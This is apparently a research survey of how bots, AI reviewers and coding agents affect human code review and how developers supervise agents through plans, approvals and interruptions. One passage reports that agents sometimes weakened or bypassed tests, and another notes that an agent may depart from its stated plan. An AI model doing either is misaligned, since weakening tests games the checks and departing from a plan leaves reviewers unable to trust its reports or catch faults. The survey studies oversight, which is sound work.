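The study didn't measure defects, so it can't show whether the maintainers were too trusting. Part of the increase in merging probably came from better contributions. Five interviewees said the bot pushed contributors to act, and the number of commits (saved sets of edits) per merged pull request rose by about 15 percent at adoption, which would fit with contributors adding tests. The longer time to merge also fits that explanation, although some of that time may have been spent waiting.

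### Noise, and bots that summarise other bots

Two of the 12 developers said discussions were quieter because repetitive bot comments disrupted them. For *Don't Disturb Me*, Wessel, Wiese and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 maintainers, contributors and bot developers about this problem. Twelve of the 21 complained of noise, the most common of the 25 difficulties the researchers identified.

Developers objected that bots posted too often, wrote comments that were too long and did too many things without being asked. Timing also mattered. A comment that appears a second after a developer submits a change does little harm, but one that arrives three minutes later sends a notification, and the developer may go back to the page expecting a question from a colleague. In one project, bots posted independently of one another, and an interviewee put their number at 30.

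Some developers said they missed important comments from people among the bots' messages. A coverage bot can therefore reduce the attention developers give to human comments, even if its own reports are accurate. For example, if a colleague's question about Chile appears between a coverage table and a licence notice, the calendar's maintainer may miss it because she has learned to scroll past bot messages. The interviews don't show how often developers missed comments this way.

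Teams dealt with noise by turning off bot comments, making bots post less often or unsubscribing from a project's notifications, though unsubscribing also hides messages written by people. *The Inconvenient Side of Software Bots on Pull Requests* (2020) proposed a "meta-bot" to stand between developers and the other bots. *Bots for Pull Requests*, a later paper by the same group, developed the idea with 32 practitioners and lists 22 design strategies. The practitioners wanted a bot to summarise the other bots' messages, and a separate place for bots on the pull request page.

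For *Together or Apart?* (2022), Ribeiro, Nascimento and colleagues built FunnelBot, a program that collects other bots' output in a single comment with sections that the reader can open. Twenty-five students who were new to a project used both FunnelBot and the usual separate comments to work out what a pull request still needed. About seven in ten considered FunnelBot the faster way to find information.

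The students were less enthusiastic about FunnelBot before they could compare it with separate comments. Of those who had seen only FunnelBot, 25 percent considered some of the information unnecessary, while nobody who had seen only the separate comments did. Grouping the messages made them easier to search but didn't make them more relevant. The experiment didn't test whether readers missed fewer human comments. Experienced maintainers, who get far more notifications than students, might also have reacted differently.

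### What language-model reviewers comment on

A coverage bot reports which lines the tests run, but people still have to read the code. A language-model reviewer reads the code itself. It might comment that the calendar fix assumes summer begins in March, and suggest a corrected line that the author can accept with a click.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison with human reviewers. It covers 278,790 discussions attached to specific lines of code in 300 open-source projects, from 2022 to November 2025. A language model sorted the opening comments by purpose, and its labels closely matched a researcher's on a sample of 383.

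More than 95 percent of the AI reviewers' comments proposed improvements to the code or reported defects. Human reviewers did both too, but 31 percent of their comments on human-written code were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. Another 4 to 6 percent shared knowledge about the project. AI reviewers rarely did either. A team that replaces human review with AI review may therefore find many of the same faults but lose much of the conversation through which people learn how the program works.

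AI reviews also led to less discussion. Between 85 and 87 percent of the discussions they started got no reply from a person, whereas about half of the discussions went beyond one comment when people reviewed other people's code. Code authors sometimes acted on an AI review without replying. A related code change directly followed about a quarter of the AI reviews of human-written code, compared with almost half of the human reviews of such code.

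### Why authors adopted fewer of the AI reviewers' suggestions

Code authors adopted 16.6 percent of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5 percent of those from human reviewers. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted if the author changed the relevant line, the new code was closer to the suggestion than to the original, and the change was still present at the merge.

The difference in adoption looks smaller in absolute numbers. Code authors adopted about 14,600 of the 88,011 suggestions from AI reviewers and about 14,500 of the 25,673 from people. But they also had to deal with about 73,400 AI suggestions that they didn't adopt, compared with about 11,200 from people, so the burden of AI review is largely in sorting through its output.

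An unadopted suggestion may still have been useful. The researchers examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply. Of these, 28.7 percent were wrong or would have broken the program, and 16.4 percent were unnecessary. But in 24 percent of cases the developer had fixed the problem in another way, and in 11.2 percent somebody said it was fixed, although the researchers found no matching change. In these last two groups, about 35 percent of the cases, the AI reviewer may have pointed out a real problem. Most AI comments got no reply, however, and developers may have had different reasons for ignoring those.

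The two adoption rates don't show what would happen if a team replaced a human reviewer with an AI one. People usually choose which faults to mention. Suppose a colleague notices six possible improvements to the calendar fix and suggests only the one about Chile, while a bot suggests all six. If the author accepts only the Chile correction, the colleague's adoption rate is 100 percent and the bot's is 17 percent, even though both reported the fault that mattered.

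Authors also have more reason to comply with a person, who may decide whether to merge the change and may be annoyed if they ignore the advice. Researchers would have to show authors the same suggestions under human and machine names to separate the effect of a suggestion's quality from the effect of its source's status. Differences in subject matter don't explain the gap, because even among suggestions about defects alone, authors adopted 16.7 percent of those from AI reviewers and 53.7 percent of those from people.

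Zhong and colleagues classified reviewers by account name, so their human category can also include AI-generated comments. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers at a large software company about their use of AI in review. Forty-six percent generated comments and posted a selection of them, and 39 percent edited generated comments before posting. If reviewers in open-source projects did the same, a language model wrote some of the accepted human suggestions, and a person removed the bad ones before posting.

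Adopted AI suggestions also made programs slightly longer, adding an average of 0.24 lines of code each, compared with 0.09 for human suggestions. They slightly increased complexity, measured by the number of separate paths through the code, while human suggestions slightly reduced it. These differences are too small to matter in one pull request but could add up over thousands. The data predate the stronger models of 2026, so current AI reviewers may do better.

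### Pull requests that only machines reviewed

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared the outcomes of coding agents' pull requests according to whether people, machines or both had reviewed them. The main comparison included only pull requests that had received comments but no approval or request for changes. Projects merged 45.2 percent of the 281 that only machines had reviewed and 68.4 percent of the 1,176 that only people had reviewed. When both had reviewed them, the rate was between 61 and 68 percent.

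Part of the gap comes from pull requests that were still open, which made up 20 percent of the machine-reviewed group and 10 percent of the human-reviewed group. Among pull requests that projects had closed or merged, the merge rate was 56 percent for the machine-reviewed group and 76 percent for the human-reviewed group.

Even this smaller gap doesn't mean that human review would have led to the other pull requests being merged. Human attention may be a result of a pull request's good prospects as well as a cause of them. A bot comments on every pull request it receives, whether or not anyone wants the change, while a person is more likely to spend time on one that seems worth merging. If a maintainer sees at a glance that the project doesn't need a change, she may close the pull request without writing anything, and it then counts as reviewed only by a machine.

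Chowdhury and colleagues blamed poor review comments for many pull requests being closed without merging. They searched the comments for words associated with serious problems, such as crashes or security holes, and checked the matches by hand. In 60.2 percent of the 98 machine-reviewed pull requests that projects closed without merging, fewer than a third of the comments concerned such problems. But they didn't calculate this for the 127 that projects merged. If the comments on those were just as poor, comment quality can't explain why the others weren't merged.

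Some of the bots in this study were not language-model reviewers. GitHub's security scanner commented on 36 of the 98 closed pull requests, more than any other tool, and Copilot commented on 24. Bots also post many comments that have little to do with reviewing code. In *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), 55.5 percent of the bots' comments fell into a leftover category, mostly messages about configuration.

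### One company before and after AI review

Following the same organisation over time is a better way to see what human reviewers do when AI review arrives. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks a medium-sized software company this way, using 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged.

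| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |

Review coverage and depth both fell, but each reviewer also had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 and only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Reviewers may therefore have read less because of the heavier workload, not just because they left the reading to the bot.

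The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Only the number of silent approvals increased, roughly doubling. For every 100 pull requests at the start, people reviewed 89 and commented on 39. By the end, there were 310 in the same length of time, and people reviewed about 211 and commented on about 65. The company's reviewers were doing more work than before, but the number of pull requests no human had reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

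Chowdhury and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Qodo, a company that sells AI review, in which 80 percent of pull requests received no human comments when AI review was on. At the company He and colleagues studied, about 79 percent of pull requests had no human review with a comment by April 2026. But that share was already about 61 percent before the change, so AI review doesn't explain most of the missing comments.

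The study can't isolate the effect of the AI reviewers. Their use spread while AI-written pull requests grew to about 90 percent of the total, and the company had no comparable teams that wrote code with AI but reviewed it without AI reviewers. Towards the end of the study, the company also let some pull requests through after an AI review and automatic approval, so part of the fall in human review came from the company's decision rather than a change in reviewers' habits.

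Coarse measures of quality stayed stable. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and a bug fix was no more likely than a new feature to follow an AI-written change within two weeks. This is good evidence against a large, sudden increase in obvious faults, but much weaker evidence about security holes or code that will be hard to maintain, which can take longer to cause trouble.

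*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, a system that automatically reviews and merges changes only if they meet conservative safety criteria. The median review time for these changes was 35 percent shorter than for changes reviewed by people. That figure overstates the time saved if people would also have reviewed these low-risk changes faster than the others.

### How much review machines now do

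AI review is now routine, but its share depends heavily on what one counts. In 2026, GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* reported that Copilot had done more than 60 million code reviews, after growing tenfold in less than a year. More than one in five code reviews on GitHub involved an agent.

In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.83 million agent-written pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 and found an AI review on 248,641 of them. The quarterly number with an AI review grew from under 100 at the start of 2025 to around 80,000 by that summer.

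| Source | Where | What was counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | All of GitHub, 2026 | Code reviews | Over 20% |
| Selvanayagam and Ghaleb | Agent-written pull requests on GitHub, 2024–26 | Pull requests with an identifiable AI review | 8.8% |
| Zhong and colleagues | 300 open-source projects, 2022–25 | Discussions of particular lines | 55.7% |
| He and colleagues | One company, April 2026 | Pull requests with an AI review | About 84% |

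The 55.7 percent figure is high partly because Zhong and colleagues chose only projects where AI had reviewed at least 100 pull requests. The 8.8 percent figure is probably too low, because many AI reviews have no recognisable signature and because it is an average over a period that began when such reviews hardly existed. GitHub's figure is the best guide to public code overall, but it counts reviews rather than pull requests, and one pull request can have several reviews.

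In most of the AI-to-AI cases, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. Copilot was the reviewer in 95.7 percent of the cases where it was also the author. Such a review isn't independent in the way a colleague's is, because a model that missed the southern hemisphere when writing the calendar fix may well miss it again when reviewing it. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb didn't test for shared blind spots, and people may also have reviewed these pull requests.

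### Whether reviewers turned to design

The studies of CI left open whether reviewers use the time automation saves to think about design. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71 percent of developers said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent since AI-assisted coding arrived, while 14 percent disagreed. This is the most direct evidence yet for that shift, but the developers were reporting on their own work, and only about 9 percent of those invited took part.

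Reviewers may talk more about design partly because they hear about it later, when the code already exists. Forty-four percent of respondents said that authors discussed design with them less before submitting a change, while 20 percent disagreed. In interviews, developers explained that it had become easy to have AI build a design and see how it worked.

Seventy-eight percent of developers said AI review had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4 percent said it had made them worse. They didn't appear to accept its comments blindly, since 89 percent of those who had seen AI comments on pull requests said they had checked whether the comments were valid.

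Developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the number of pull requests than those who didn't, probably because people with too much to review are more likely to seek help. Forty-seven percent of developers said it had become more common for them to review a change less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19 percent said it had become less common. A reviewer can spend a larger share of her time on design and still look at each change less closely than before.

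## How do people review code written by agents?

Review may be the first time a person reads an agent's change, so skipping review matters more for an agent's change than for a person's. Since 2025, researchers have been counting agents' changes that nobody reviewed.

### The AIDev dataset

Most of these counts come from one public dataset, *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). It contains 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents had opened on GitHub by 1 August 2025: OpenAI's Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* introduced a first release in July 2025, with about half as many pull requests.

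Studies of review mostly use a subset of AIDev that also includes comments, approvals and edits. It covers 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) counts 21,799 pull requests from Codex and only 459 from Claude Code, so an average over the whole subset mostly describes Codex. The records end in the summer of 2025 and cover people's first months with agents much weaker than today's.

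AIDev identifies an agent's work by signs such as the account or branch name. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, checked 325 merged pull requests by hand. The agent had made all the substantive changes in 67 percent of them, an agent and a person had both contributed in 22 percent, and a person had made all the changes in 6 percent. The rest were unclear. This mixing probably makes agents' and people's pull requests look more alike than they are.

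### How many changes get a human comment

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review on 20,621 of the 33,596 pull requests, or 61 percent. People took part in reviewing only 16 percent.

The researchers studied projects with pull requests from both agents and people to find out whether people treat agents' work differently from each other's. The table gives their counts as shares of all pull requests of each kind.

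| Who commented | Agent-written (9,616) | Human-written (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2,781 (28.9%) | 1,924 (34.5%) |
| Only machines | 3,939 (41.0%) | 1,932 (34.7%) |
| People and machines | 2,344 (24.4%) | 798 (14.3%) |
| Only people | 552 (5.7%) | 920 (16.5%) |

People were about equally likely to comment on agent-written and human-written pull requests. The last two rows together show some human review on 2,896 of 9,616 agent-written pull requests (2,344 + 552, or 30.1 percent) and 1,718 of 5,574 human-written ones (798 + 920, or 30.8 percent). But review by people alone was almost three times as common for human-written changes.

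*Who Approved This?*, a 2026 paper about merge approvals at a financial technology startup, correctly cites Duma and colleagues as finding that most AI-generated pull requests received no human review. In the same projects, 69 percent of human-written pull requests also received no human review.

The 61 percent figure comes largely from projects outside the shared set, where 17,840 of 23,980 agent-written pull requests (74 percent) had no review. AIDev's human-written sample comes from projects with at least 500 stars, so the projects outside the shared set are mostly less popular. Many may have only one active developer, with no colleague to ask for a review.

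Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if somebody had approved it. Their total of 39,122 comments matches AIDev's number of general discussion comments. AIDev stores approvals and comments on specific lines separately, so the study apparently missed reviewers who left only those. The comparison between agents and people is more reliable than either percentage, because the same omission affects both.

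The difference in human-only review may also be partly an artefact of counting replies by the pull request's own author. If the maintainer asks an agent about Chile and it replies, the conversation is no longer human-only, but it would be if a volunteer had replied instead. The study doesn't mention filtering out such replies.

The content of the comments differed more clearly. On agent-written pull requests, 26 percent of human comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with fewer than 2 percent on human-written ones. A person who gives such an instruction may have studied the code carefully or may only have seen a failed automated check.

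### The recovery in coverage

Agarwal and colleagues followed projects for longer. They sampled projects with pull requests from both agents and people, retrieved the full histories of 2,860 of them up to February 2026, and looked at merged pull requests. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12 percent, slightly below the steady rate of about 14 percent for people's pull requests.

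These rates are much lower than those Duma and colleagues reported, even for human-written changes. Agarwal and colleagues counted only merged pull requests and used a broader record of reviews and comments. They also counted an author's comments on their own change as human review.

In every month, the median project merged almost none of its agents' pull requests without review, so the recovery doesn't mean that the typical project changed its habits. A minority of projects accounted for most of the unreviewed merges, and the overall rate could have fallen because those projects began to review more or because they made up less of the total. The share of projects that merged every agent-written pull request without review fell from 34 percent in May 2025 to 13 percent in February 2026, which suggests that at least some of them began to review more.

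Projects that merged some changes without review skipped it for 69 percent of agents' changes to tests, 41 percent of their refactorings (rewrites meant to leave the program's behaviour unchanged) and 25 percent of their bug fixes. For people's changes, the rate varied less by type, from 8 to 14 percent.

Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as sorting by perceived risk. Such sorting is a sensible way to save time if tests are low-risk, but a weak test also weakens the check on later changes. Agents in the library-upgrade experiment sometimes weakened or bypassed tests. If nobody reads the new test for the calendar program, a green tick may show only that the agent's code passes the agent's own test.

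### Whether the invoker counts as a reviewer

Agarwal and colleagues also recorded who took part in each review. These figures weight every project equally and cover the whole period, including the early months when review was rare.

| Humans who took part | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the invoker or author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
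| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the agent is a tool, the invoker is the author and cannot independently review the result. Only the last two rows then count as independent review, which covers 25.4 percent of agents' changes and 48 percent of people's. But if the agent is the author, the invoker can be an independent reviewer. Counting invokers' reviews adds 40.1 percentage points and raises the agents' figure to 65.5 percent, while people's stays at 48 percent. On this reading, agents' work seems to get more independent review than people's.

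There is some reason to count the invoker as a reviewer, because they didn't write the fifteen lines and may notice a mistake that the agent missed. But the invoker chose and described the task. If the request mentioned only summer time in Europe, the invoker is likely to judge the fix by European dates too, while a colleague from Chile might not. Invokers also usually want the task finished, and their review does little to spread knowledge of the code through the team.

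For these reasons, the lower figure is the better measure of independent review, but it isn't the share of agents' changes that somebody checked. The 40.1 percent had some kind of human check, though the invoker may have commented without reading the code.

Independence also recovered less than coverage. Among reviewed agent-written changes, the share of projects where only the people who invoked the agents took part fell modestly. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from more changes getting any review, and less from additional people joining in. Results like these changed direction depending on the definition used, which led the researchers to develop a causal theory of review.

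Approvals are also becoming harder to interpret. According to *Who Approved This?* (2026), Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but don't approve any, while GitHub's review agent can approve pull requests. The paper notes that the large studies use public projects, where an agent's identity is often visible. At a company where agents work through employees' accounts, a log could record an agent's approval under a person's name.

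### How much reviewers say about agents' code

In open-source projects, people comment less on agents' pull requests than on those written by humans. In Duma and colleagues' data, pull requests with any human comment have about 1.4 human comments each if an agent wrote them and 2.4 if a person did, excluding instructions to AI tools and messages about automation. Some of these comments are only thanks or short approvals, and people's replies on their own pull requests may inflate the second number.

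Agarwal and colleagues found that 50.2 percent of agents' pull requests had no review comments, compared with 37.9 percent of people's. Agents' changes also merged faster, although their median time to merge grew from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026. For people's changes, it grew from about five hours to eight.

At the software company that He and colleagues studied, by contrast, pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9 percent more human comments than others and took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to the merge. They were no less likely to get a human review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a similar finding by Zhong and colleagues that review conversations in open-source projects took 11.8 percent more rounds when the code was AI-generated.

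The company comparison is better controlled in that it uses changes by the same developer in the same month and adjusts for their size. An open-source comparison can pick up differences between the people who use agents and those who don't. But a single company with paid reviewers may have stricter review habits than most volunteer projects.

### Four hundred reviewers and the question of habituation

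To find out whether reviewers become less careful with practice, researchers have to follow the same reviewers over time rather than compare agents' changes with people's. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people in AIDev who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. Together they submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months.

The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half to 36.8 percent in the second. About 52 percent of the reviewers approved more often in the second half, 28 percent approved less often, and 20 percent didn't change.

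People also wrote fewer comments on particular lines of code, averaging 1.01 per review in the first tenth of the reviews and 0.79 in the last tenth. The median time from opening a pull request to its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, perhaps because reviewers had a longer queue.

Yu and colleagues emphasise a larger rise in approval, 14.5 percentage points, from 27.9 percent in the first tenth of reviews to 42.4 percent in the last. Much of the difference between 14.5 and 6.7 points arises because a steady rise is larger when measured from end to end than between the averages of its two halves. The first five tenths average 29.3 percent and the last five 36.7 percent, a difference of 7.4 points.

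The larger figure may also reflect who remains in the late group, since people who like what an agent produces are probably more likely to keep reviewing its work. Suppose one reviewer approves 20 percent of agents' pull requests and stops after ten, while another approves 50 percent and reviews a hundred. Their combined approval rate is 35 percent over their first ten reviews each and 50 percent afterwards, even though neither reviewer's own rate changes.

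This would matter if the researchers pooled all the reviews and sorted them by their position in each person's sequence, as their description seems to allow. The last group would then contain only the busiest reviewers. If they instead divided each person's sequence into tenths, the same people would appear in every group. Either way, the 14.5 points may not describe all 400 people, because a nearly identical table in their follow-up paper covers only the 173 with at least 20 reviews. The paired halves avoid the problem by comparing each person with their own past, so 6.7 points is the better estimate.

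### Less careful reviewers or better agents?

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose the most also tended to reduce their commenting the most. They argue that people who had simply learned to trust the agents would have approved more while inspecting the code as closely as before.

But reviewers also comment less when there are fewer faults to find. If an agent's code used to mishandle the southern hemisphere and no longer does, a reviewer who reads every line will comment less and approve more. Better agents would therefore produce the same combination. The agents received updates during 2025, and the study did not measure the quality of their code.

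Two checks offer some evidence against this explanation. First, approval was more closely associated with a person's experience than with the date. If the agents had improved for everybody at the same time, the date should have mattered more. But people also learn to give agents clearer instructions and suitable tasks, so the changes they review may improve as they gain experience.

The second check used human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 37.8 percent of these and 30.7 percent of the agents' pull requests. By June, they approved 29.1 percent of the human-written ones, and the rate for agents was about 10 points higher. Reviewers had not become more lenient about everything, which is evidence against a general loss of care, but the results would also fit if only the agents had improved. The human-written sample includes nothing opened after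 June, so its July approval rate of 22.2 percent comes from older pull requests that were probably harder to settle.

The agents' pull requests stayed about the same size, though size doesn't measure quality. The rise was clear only for Copilot, at 9.1 points. For Devin, Codex and Cursor, the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no change.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, September 2026), a follow-up study of 10,104 comments by these reviewers, found no decline in variety of vocabulary, information content, references to specific code or suggestions that an author could act on. Comments averaged 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last, and the share with a question, suggested action or piece of code fell only from 73.3 to 70.7 percent.

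The comments people still wrote were therefore about as useful as before, at least by these measures. This makes it less likely that reviewers had begun writing empty comments for show. It doesn't rule out habituation, because a reviewer who stops reading the code can approve it without leaving a comment to analyse.

A second method, which compares comments by meaning, did detect changes in individual reviewers' comments over time, but in different directions for different people. The changes could come from new topics or from reduced attention, so they don't establish habituation either.

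Yu and colleagues showed that repeat reviewers approved more and commented less. Whether those reviewers were too trusting depends on how many faults they missed, which nobody has measured for these 400 people. An experiment could insert known faults into agents' pull requests and check whether experienced reviewers catch fewer of them.

### Can coverage recover while depth falls?

The recovery in coverage that Agarwal and colleagues found hardly overlaps in time with the decline in comments that Yu and colleagues found, since the AIDev reviews end in July 2025 and most of the recovery came later. But better coverage can lower the average number of comments on its own. Suppose a project's reviewers examine the 50 most difficult of 100 agent-written changes and write two comments on each. They then start to review 36 of the easy ones too, with one comment for every two changes. The average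 falls from 2 comments per reviewed change to about 1.4, although they examine the difficult changes as closely as before.

The most direct evidence that people can keep reviewing the same share of code but in less depth comes from open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined projects from 224 organisations in early 2024 and again from late 2025 to mid-2026. The share of pull requests with no detected AI use that received a formal review by another person stayed at about 80 percent. But by June 2026, comments per thousand changed lines on these reviewed pull requests had fallen to 46 percent of the early-2024 rate. On reviewed pull requests with signs of AI use, comments had fallen to 36 percent of that rate.

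AI may also partly explain the decline on supposedly human-written code, because the researchers could detect AI use only where developers had left traces of it. Regular contributors also submitted far more code, with a median increase of 183 percent. If a contributor submits 2.83 times as much code and gets 46 percent as many comments per line, they receive about 30 percent more comments in total. This rough calculation combines a median with an average, but it suggests that reviewers may have written as much as before and spread it over more code.

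Reviewers gave much less attention to 42 accounts that used automation to submit pull requests and had at least 300 merged in a quarter. Review coverage for these accounts fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. Among projects active throughout the period, coverage was about 40 percent. Only 3 to 7 percent of the accounts' pull requests had a human comment on any line. The accounts were chosen by volume, not by evidence of AI, so some of the pull requests could be a person's scripted updates.

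Other pull requests with signs of AI use typically had coverage about 8 points lower than those without such signs. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted every contributor equally, which suggests that it came from the most prolific contributors.

### Has automated review overtaken human review?

The claim that automated review has overtaken human review comes from He and colleagues' study of one company. By April 2026, about 84 percent of the company's pull requests had an AI review and 68 percent had a human review, so at least 52 percent had both.

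Later papers summarise the result differently. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) correctly describes it as a finding about one enterprise. Newman and colleagues also attribute it to one company but say that AI review largely replaced human review there. That is too strong if it means that people stopped reviewing. It is closer to the truth for written feedback, because the share of pull requests on which people gave it fell by about half.

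Whether the claim holds for public projects depends on what counts as a review. In the shared projects that Duma and colleagues studied, machines had commented on 65 percent of agent-written pull requests in early 2025, and people on 30 percent. But the machine comments probably include coverage reports and other routine messages, and the human count leaves out approvals without comments. Agarwal and colleagues used a broader definition with later data and found some human review on about 88 percent of agents' merged changes.

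Some developers want machines to take over code review. Newman and colleagues quote StrongDM's instructions to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." *The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes a less drastic rule. Agents would check every change, and people would approve only high-risk changes, new kinds of design, and code for which a named person is legally responsible. On this view, a low rate of human review can be deliberate, and the quality of the merged code is what matters.

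### Reverts and later changes

Kraishan followed merged pull requests for 90 days and looked for reverts, which undo an earlier change.

| Author | Merged pull requests | Followed by a revert |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | 3,035 | 11.5% |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people. Codex's low rate is surprising because people reviewed so little of its work. AIDev has review records for 5.4 percent of Codex's pull requests, compared with 51.2 percent of Copilot's.

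The revert rate is weak evidence that Codex's code needed less review. Kraishan searched for commits that mentioned a revert and touched the file that the pull request had changed most. This search also counts commits that reverted other work in the same file, so frequently edited files have higher rates regardless of the quality of the change. Most of the Codex pull requests came from projects outside the human comparison group, and those projects may be less active. Maintainers who merge changes without reading them may also be slow to notice which ones they should undo.

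Kraishan measures churn as the number of later commits to the file per 100 lines of the original change. The median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people. This comparison also needs care, because Claude Code's typical pull request was more than nine times as long, at 495 lines compared with 52. If both kinds of pull request were followed by two or three commits, dividing by length would produce roughly this gap.

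Rahman and colleagues instead followed 648,959 lines in 215 projects until somebody changed or deleted them. When every pull request had equal weight, agents' lines were 17 percent less likely than people's to be modified at any given time (a hazard ratio of 0.83). The difference was not significant when every line had equal weight, which let a few huge pull requests dominate. Bug fixes made up a similar share of the modifications, 35.6 percent for agents' code and 32.5 percent for people's.

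Other researchers have reached different conclusions, so Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, repeated their analysis in 88 ways. In nearly all of these analyses, code from the more closely supervised agents, mainly Copilot, lasted at least as long as people's code. For Devin, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects suggested that its code was modified sooner than people's code when the researchers treated every line as independent. Only three suggested this when the researchers accounted for one commit often changing many lines in the same project. The researchers found no difference when they compared code within projects.

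The paper also reports Xia and Miller's finding that agents' code was replaced at about the same rate as people's but needed bug fixes at a 49 percent higher rate. When Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their own data, the result for bug fixes depended on how they classified the purpose of a change. Some studies found more repairs, but there is no consistent sign that merged agent code from 2025 needed repair unusually quickly.

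Long survival doesn't prove quality, however. Developers may leave a line alone because it works, because nobody uses it or because nobody understands it well enough to change it. People made most of the later modifications to agents' code, whichever way Rahman and colleagues counted. A developer who skips reviewing a calendar fix in June may still have to work out what its fifteen lines do in October, when the clocks change.

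## How closely do people watch an agent while it works?

A pull request contains the code an agent wrote, but not everything the agent did. To fix the calendar, an agent might run the tests, install a time-zone library, read a settings file that contains an access key and delete some old data. The reviewer sees only the fifteen lines of code in the pull request. Anyone who wants to check the other actions has to do so before or during the work.

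Earlier tools did not need to be watched while they worked because they ran fixed steps. A CI service follows its configuration file, and Dependabot changes a version number, so a maintainer can decide once what each tool is allowed to do. An agent chooses its steps as it works and may choose different ones if given the same task again.

### Plans, requests and interruptions

The calendar's maintainer can ask the agent for a plan and correct it before work begins. The agent may then ask her to approve or reject an action, such as running a command, before taking it. She can also interrupt the agent at any time to redirect or stop it. If she turns on automatic approval, the agent acts without asking her.

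For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits in advance, worked on plans with the agent and reviewed the results, but they rarely watched the agent work. They tended to give it small tasks that it finished quickly, so there was often little to watch. Many also treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, which is risky if the agent departs from the plan.

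Other researchers have also found that developers don't try to follow every step. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 developers using agents on their own projects and identified waiting and monitoring as separate stages of supervision. Of 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two only when something risky or unexpected happened.

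### What Anthropic's usage data show

The largest study of how people supervise agents is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which draws on millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic reported approval rates separately in two articles about automatic approval, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

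| Measure | Result | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests approved | 93%, and 97% in the later article | Claude Code users, number not given |
| Plans rejected | 39% | Claude Code users, number not given |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% for users with under 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions | People who signed up after 19 September 2025 |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% at around 10 sessions, about 9% for experienced users | The same group |

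A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Experienced users approved more automatically and also interrupted more often.

The most experienced users were unusually active, since reaching 750 sessions between mid-September and the study's publication took an average of about five a day, including weekends. They may have supervised agents differently from the start, so the figures don't show how a typical user changes with practice. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the increase may come from people gradually finding the setting they preferred.

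### Reflex or active monitoring?

One interpretation is that developers see so many harmless permission requests that they approve them without reading, and eventually turn the requests off. The August article supports this interpretation, since by then 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off.

On the other reading, experienced users have stopped approving each step because they watch the work as a whole and intervene when necessary. Anthropic favoured this explanation in February, citing the higher interruption rate. The high rejection rate for plans also suggests that people pay attention when they have something substantial to judge, although they may reject a plan just to ask for a revision.

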